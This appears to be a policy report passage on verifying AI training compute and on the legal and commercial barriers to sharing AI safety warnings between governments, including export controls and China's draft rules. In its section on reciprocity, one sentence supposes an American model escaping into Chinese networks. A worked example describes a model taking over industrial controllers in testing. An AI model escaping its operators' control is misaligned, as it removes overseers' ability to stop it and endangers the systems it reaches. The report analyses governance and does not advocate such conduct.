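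Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second of the question being sent, the chip is at most 150 km from the server. The reply need not reveal the exact building, which should appeal to a government that fears an attack. But the method is only as secure as the key, and most chips would need new features or an extra processor.

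Electricity data can reveal a site but little about the work done there. At the efficiency of the sites Epoch AI has measured, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws between about 8 and 21 megawatts. A grid operator would know about a customer of that size, but many factories use as much power, so somebody would still have to find out what the customer does.

Governments also treat detailed maps of their grids as military secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that a secure computer could compare one country's declared grid data with another's own estimates, and report only the differences. But the answers could still reveal more about the grid than intended, or the questions could reveal what the other country's spies already know. It would be simpler for the national regulator to check its list of clusters against a list of the largest electricity customers, and let foreign auditors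 examine the procedure.

Inspectors can use satellite images, building permits, company announcements and the records of cooling or power equipment suppliers to help decide where to visit. During construction, they can also compare a building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues regard all this as supporting evidence, because a government determined to hide a site could defeat each method separately.

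Intelligence agencies would probably remain the most important source of leads. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other. That works for violations by a rival, but a smaller country would have less reason to trust the United States or China to report their own allies.

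### People who would know

A large AI project employs many people, any of whom might notice that a declaration was wrong. Published lists of contributors include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most of the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe a programme in which companies regularly send relevant employees to an office the checker controls. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the company cannot tell who has reported something. Employees could read the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer and say whether they are accurate. Employer and checker would agree beforehand on what staff may discuss, to keep the visits from becoming a way to collect trade secrets. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help; the US securities regulator reported awarding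 them about $600 million in 2023.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful alongside technical checks because governments can set them up quickly. The more cautious view seems right for an agreement between the United States and China, because an employee who reports a state-backed project risks far more than losing a job. These methods will also become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people work on each model.

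### Cost and readiness

By the researchers' estimates, governments could already check where declared chips are but not what they compute.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Possible now, given access |
| Satellite images and public sources | Already in use |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible after limited preparation |
| Chip supply records | Feasible for new chips, harder for existing ones |
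| Limits on network speed | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps and other added devices | From several months to two years for early versions |
| Recomputation of samples | Small pilots |
| New security features in chips | Several years |

Harack and colleagues give the shortest estimate for added devices. They think some could be ready after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect a more ambitious design, a secure processor attached to each chip, to take up to two years to develop and test. Installation would take longer. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurement might require a device for every chip, and therefore millions of devices, although one per rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

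Checks built into the chips would be the most expensive option if existing chips proved insecure. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, almost four times the capital cost of the Abilene site. They therefore prefer added devices for chips already in use. Harack and colleagues give no total cost for their proposals.

Spending on research has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the main type of added device, and a further $2–10 million expected in 2025 for hardware methods more generally. By mid-2026, Amodo had a working pilot that tested recomputation and network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tried to defeat the checks and published the results, including the failures.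 These experiments are useful, but a rack holds only a few dozen such chips.

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on data centre computations but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. Political commitment is the less certain part of the estimate, since the five years begin only when governments make the effort. AI tools that write and check code may shorten the software work, but someone still has to manufacture, inspect and install the equipment.

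Governments could start a register before all of this is in place. They could begin with clusters, which inspectors can already count, and accept declarations of runs without full technical checks. Companies could keep their logs and hand over cryptographic commitments to those logs, which would cost very little. Baker and colleagues suggest that stored records might deter cheating even before good tests exist, because a company cannot know what a later test will reveal.

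### When the figures do not add up

Most discrepancies will probably have innocent explanations. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission like those that arms-control treaties have used. If maintenance records show that the whole cluster stood idle for eight weeks while technicians replaced the cooling system, that accounts for almost all of the missing 2 × 10^26 operations. The electricity bills should show lower power use over the same eight weeks.

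If questions remain, inspectors could examine more samples, interview more staff or ask to see some of the code. Each step exposes more of the company's work, so the company has a reason to keep good records from the start. In an extreme case, Baker and colleagues would let the checker demand that the chips be switched off during an investigation. That might suit a ban on dangerous training, but it would be out of proportion for a register, where the secretariat could mark the entry as unresolved and tell the other members how large the gap is.

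## Legal, commercial and security barriers to sharing across borders

A secretariat can tell its members that a declaration is inconsistent only if it has received the declaration. Most of the information a register needs starts in a company's files and passes through a national regulator. The company or the regulator may have no legal right to send it abroad, or may prefer not to.

### Officials' duties of secrecy

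Companies trust regulators with trade secrets partly because officials who reveal them face punishment. A US federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. The 2023 order on reporting training runs was based on the Defense Production Act. Under that act, if a company asks for confidentiality, officials may disclose its information only after the president, or someone acting for the president, decides that withholding it would harm national defence. While the order was in force, a Commerce Department official who knew of a planned run therefore could not freely share that information with a counterpart in London.

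Lawmakers can fix this by allowing sharing with foreign recipients in the same law that authorizes collecting the information, as Article 78 of the EU's AI Act does. They could limit the permission to a few facts, such as a training run's developer, starting month and approximate size. Companies would then know in advance what could leave the country, and other governments would still get most of what they need.

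Classified information is harder to share because the US government gives it only to governments it trusts to protect it, which rules out China. Test results that concern weapons are especially likely to be secret. In 2024, specialists from the US nuclear weapons agency tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal sensitive nuclear information. They worked in a top-secret setting and Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so other governments could learn only that the test had taken place.

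Intelligence agencies often share classified findings by adding a "tear line" to a report and writing a short version below it for partners, leaving out sources and methods. Evaluators could report a classified AI test the same way, with two sentences below the line on whether the model crossed a danger threshold and which systems need protection. Partners would have to trust the result without seeing how it was reached.

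### Competition law

Developers could also warn each other directly, but competition law limits what rivals may exchange. For years, companies that sold tractors in Britain shared detailed figures on each other's sales. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992 because a few companies dominated the market and the figures let each of them see quickly when a rival was winning customers. The Commission did not have to show that the companies had fixed prices, and the EU's highest court upheld its decision in 1998.

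Only five to ten companies can carry out the largest training runs, so their lawyers would worry about a similar exchange. If two of them told each other the dates and sizes of their next runs, each could adjust its plans. Reporting to a government avoids most of this problem, provided officials do not pass one company's plans to another.

Lawmakers can also exempt particular kinds of information from antitrust law. A 2015 US law protected companies from antitrust claims for exchanging information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could cover incidents and dangerous test results but exclude future training runs, because other developers have no safety reason to know about those in detail.

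### Export licences for information

Under American rules, sending an email can count as an export. A company may need a licence to send controlled technical information abroad, or even to show it to a foreign citizen inside the United States.

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a finished model. Brookings recounts that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and received an order three days later restricting foreign access to Fable and the more capable Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users. An order this broad could shut out a foreign government's testers unless it exempted them.

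A message reporting only that a model has passed a threshold for cyberattack capability should rarely need an export licence, because the recipient can't use it to build anything. The prompts, tools and attack code from the test might well need one.

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain hacking software and the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a newly discovered flaw to a foreign software company. In 2017, members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. AI export rules could include a similar exemption for warnings to designated government offices. It would need careful limits, because attack code sent with a warning is just as dangerous as attack code sent alone.

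### China's draft controls and data laws

In October 2026, China proposed its own controls on AI technologies that would extend an existing export-control catalogue. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export technologies the catalogue prohibits, need a licence for those it restricts, and only have to register contracts for the rest.

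The announcement by China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), lists 23 additions in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. The thresholds below are those reported by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained on China's "core data", powerful agents for defence or critical infrastructure, AI that generates malicious code |
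| Restricted | Models trained on "important data", AI that helps find software flaws, and the core technology of models that used at least 10^26 FLOP, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards |
| Not covered | Access through apps or websites, technology already in the public domain |

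The draft would give China a compute threshold, which its rules on AI services lack, at the same level as the one in California and New York. Chinese developers would need to know their training compute to tell whether they needed a licence. But like other export controls, the draft would not cover a training run that stayed inside the country.

Declaring only the size of a training run probably would not count as exporting technology. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. Stating that a run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP involves none of these, though the ministry can add other cases that require registration.

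Checking a declaration about a training run is more likely to raise export-control problems than making the declaration. To recompute part of the run in a neutral country, a company would have to send saved models and code there, and both could be restricted technology. A detailed warning about how a Chinese model finds software flaws could also need an export licence.

The exemptions that Xinhua reported do not mention safety warnings or inspections. That may be an oversight, because the draft seems meant mainly to keep valuable companies and know-how in China. 荣 links the draft to Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry says it also wants to prevent misuse, so it might well accept an exemption for warnings.

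China's data laws are a separate obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. "Important data" needs a security assessment before going to any foreign recipient. Regulators decide what counts as important and could easily include details of the largest clusters. The assessment can take 45 working days, about nine weeks, by which time a 90-day training run that started on the same day would be 70% complete. Standing approval for notices in a standard format would avoid this delay.

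China has made such an arrangement before. For more than a decade it kept American inspectors from fully checking the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 the US Congress threatened to ban the companies from American exchanges. The two countries' regulators reached an agreement in August 2022, and inspectors examined the auditors' work in Hong Kong that autumn. Washington had strong leverage in that dispute because Chinese companies wanted American investors, but it has nothing similar over a register.

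### What a notice tells a competitor

Even if the law allowed a precise notice, a developer would have commercial reasons to object to it. Suppose the notice lists a run by Company A that uses 100,000 chips and 3 × 10^26 FLOP and starts on 1 March. A competitor can work out that the run should end around 30 May, which suggests a summer launch. The competitor also learns that Company A will have fewer chips for customers and experiments that spring. The competitor might then cut its prices while Company A is short of capacity, or rush its own safety tests to launch first.

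Developers speed up releases in response to competitors. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Notice of a large training run could prompt the same reaction months before the model is finished.

A government that learned a rival was planning a run five times larger than any before could respond similarly, by asking for talks or funding a larger run of its own. Secrecy can also speed up a race. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume that it is recklessly sacrificing safety. Disclosing the true size of a planned run would calm them only if the run were smaller than they had feared.

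Governments could reduce the commercial risk by disclosing only the approximate size of a training run and forbidding the officials who receive the notice to share it with domestic companies. The sending government could not check whether those officials obeyed, particularly in a country where the state and its developers work closely together. Delaying the notice until the run ended would protect the company better, but other governments would have much less time to ask for talks or testing.

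### Which subjects rivals can discuss

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how it used devices called permissive action links to prevent people from setting off nuclear weapons without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this precedent to ask whether Washington could help make Chinese AI safer without making it more capable. It recommends that American officials avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

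RAND's main argument is that safety research often improves capabilities too:

- Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it follow any set of values, including the Chinese Communist Party's.
- A test of a model's hacking ability can become a way to train that ability.
- Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs.

Armies might also use AI more if it were safer. The United States withheld permissive action links from Pakistan partly because officials feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

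Even if Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, RAND argues that a lead of only a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast in 2026 makes this argument stronger than it was in January 2025.

RAND still favors talks between American and Chinese experts, because earlier contact made it easier to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. It also thinks the United States could learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting.

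RAND's advice is sensible for a dialogue, but it does not solve the problem of warnings. Officials could discuss how to report incidents for years without reporting any. The most useful part of the warning in the Shanghai example was technical.

Sheehan would allow more technical exchange. He suggests that a method that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is probably worth sharing even with an adversary. The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale. If a technical discussion seems too risky, officials could talk about broader approaches to testing instead.

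*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in four areas of research could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

| Research area | General advance | Help to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
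|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely when checking known facts | Often avoidable | Details of chips and site security | Hidden weaknesses in shared tools |
| Protocols and good practice | Little risk | Minimal | Avoidable with careful choice of topic | No direct risk, but states may steer standards in their own favour |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but probably small | Possible, but hard to hide | Details of national systems | Misuse of computing, or tampering |
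| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Methods that draw out a model's full ability | High for cyber or weapons tests | Depends on access to the model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the latter two. A method for confirming how much compute a run used probably would not help anyone build a better model, they note, which is encouraging for a register.

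The study bases these judgements on reasoning and past examples, and does not weigh the benefits of cooperation. It concerns joint research rather than the exchange of results. Evaluations are among the harder areas to share, but they produce the information another government may want most. A government can report that a model failed a test without explaining how to run the test, but the recipient then cannot judge whether the test was any good.

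### How a warning loses its detail

Information shared across borders can still be useless if countries count training compute differently. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training run, 2 × 10^25 for post-training and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. California would count the first two, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, and the EU would count all three, for 1.2 × 10^26. A country that counted only the main run would report 9 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. Governments could avoid this by reporting each part separately.

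Warnings in words have a similar problem. Suppose a company in Paris finds that its unreleased model can take over a common water-pump controller without human help. Japanese waterworks use thousands of them, and the company plans to release the model on 1 May.

| Date | Who has the warning | What it says | What could stop or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company's testers | The model took over a named controller in eight of ten attempts | Managers want more tests first |
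| 12 March | The company's lawyers | The model can attack industrial equipment | Nobody has suffered harm, so the incident rules probably do not apply |
| 15 March | The EU's AI Office | The same, with the release date | There is no confidentiality arrangement with Japan, or a security service wants to keep the flaw secret |
| 29 March | EU diplomats in Tokyo | A new European model may threaten infrastructure | The diplomats cannot answer technical questions |
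| 2 April | Japan's foreign minister | European officials are worried about AI and infrastructure | The minister does not run any waterworks |

The minister hears about the problem 29 days before the release, which could be enough time to protect the most important pumps. But the warning no longer includes the controller's name or the release date. If the minister's staff ask for details, their question has to go back through the same offices. Fragmented bureaucracies create a similar risk in the US-China talks.

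A standard form would preserve more of the message. It could have fields for the affected equipment, what the model did, how often it succeeded, the release date and how to protect the equipment. Officials could mark a field as withheld but not delete it, so the recipient would know what to ask for. The AI Office could also send the form directly to Japan's cybersecurity team while diplomats informed the minister. National cybersecurity teams already exchange information about software flaws this way.

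Faster warnings are based on less reliable results. If the company sent its warning on 1 March and the model then failed most of the repeat tests, Japanese waterworks would have spent money protecting against a much smaller danger than the warning described. After a few such warnings, they might stop responding.

### Why governments report selectively

Governments are keen to report good news, so one that takes part in an AI information exchange might describe its testing rules at length and leave out a model that failed. It might also exaggerate the size of a training run to seem further ahead.

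The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident if dangerous radiation may cross a border. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under the convention, so governments kept some discretion over the most sensitive cases.

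Honest reporting can also hurt the country that reports. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments quickly banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant had already reached Europe. A government that reported a dangerous AI model might similarly face bans on its companies' other products. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to ban unrelated products because of a report, while keeping the right to block the dangerous model.

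Governments are also more likely to share information about an incident if staying silent would not keep it secret. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization can ask a government about an outbreak reported in the news or by another unofficial source, and the government should give an initial reply within 24 hours. An AI secretariat could ask about rumoured accidents in the same way. Internal test failures would be easier to hide, because people outside the company might never hear about them.

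Sheehan thinks direct talks can provide some evidence even without trust. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, American experts can usually tell from a detailed conversation whether the officials have thought about it. Such talks would help the US government judge China's competence, but they would not reveal an undeclared training run.

### Ways to share less

Governments could try to make sharing more acceptable by sending less information or sending it to fewer people. This is what another government might learn about Company A's run under different arrangements:

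| Arrangement | What the other government learns | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Full notice | Company A will start a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March | Ask for talks or a chance to test the model |
| Approximate notice | A run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP will start this spring | Prepare, and ask who the developer is |
| Quarterly total | Three runs used 9 × 10^26 FLOP altogether | Follow long-term trends |
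| Intermediary's conclusion | The country has declared all its large runs | Nothing about this run |

The approximate notice seems the best compromise for a general register. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with cameras of a limited, agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or provide its own. Size bands would similarly limit detail about training runs. If the notice also named the developer, the other government would lose little compared with the full version.

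Publishing total compute use protects companies' individual figures only if the total covers enough companies. If two developers use 5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter and their government publishes a total of 8 × 10^26, each can find the other's figure by subtracting its own. With three or more developers, the total hides individual figures better, but other governments cannot tell from it whether there was one enormous run or several ordinary ones.

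Reciprocity means each side shares only if the other does. It reassures governments that fear giving away more than they get, and it makes sense for routine declarations. But it can let the less willing side determine how much both share, and one side's refusal can end the exchange, as happened with New START. Brookings and Sheehan both argue that the US-China dialogue should not be a negotiation in which each side trades safety measures for concessions. Warnings in particular should not depend on reciprocity. If an American model escaped into Chinese networks, Washington would want China to stop it whether or not Beijing had sent any warnings itself.

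Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of detail. Cybersecurity teams already label messages by who may read them, from named recipients to the general public. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos from the public but let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their systems. According to Brookings, the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's head refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

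Under tiered access, outsiders can still benefit when a software company publishes a fix, but they get the fix later and have to trust the people with access to report what they find. In a register, a cybersecurity team might see which flaw a model can exploit, while foreign ministries see only the developer and the release date. Someone would have to assign each message to a tier quickly, and cautious officials would tend to choose the most restrictive one.

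A trusted intermediary can compare confidential data without showing it to everyone. Satellite operators, some of them direct competitors, set up the Space Data Association in 2009 to pool precise data on where their satellites are and where they are going. Its system checks for possible collisions and warns the operators involved, so members do not have to publish their data.

An AI intermediary could receive the Paris company's test result, find out which countries use the pump controller, and warn only those countries without naming the company. It would need technical staff on call at all hours, and its files would be an obvious target for spies. Anonymity would also limit what the recipients could do. Japan could protect its waterworks without knowing who had built the model, but it could not ask the company to delay the release.
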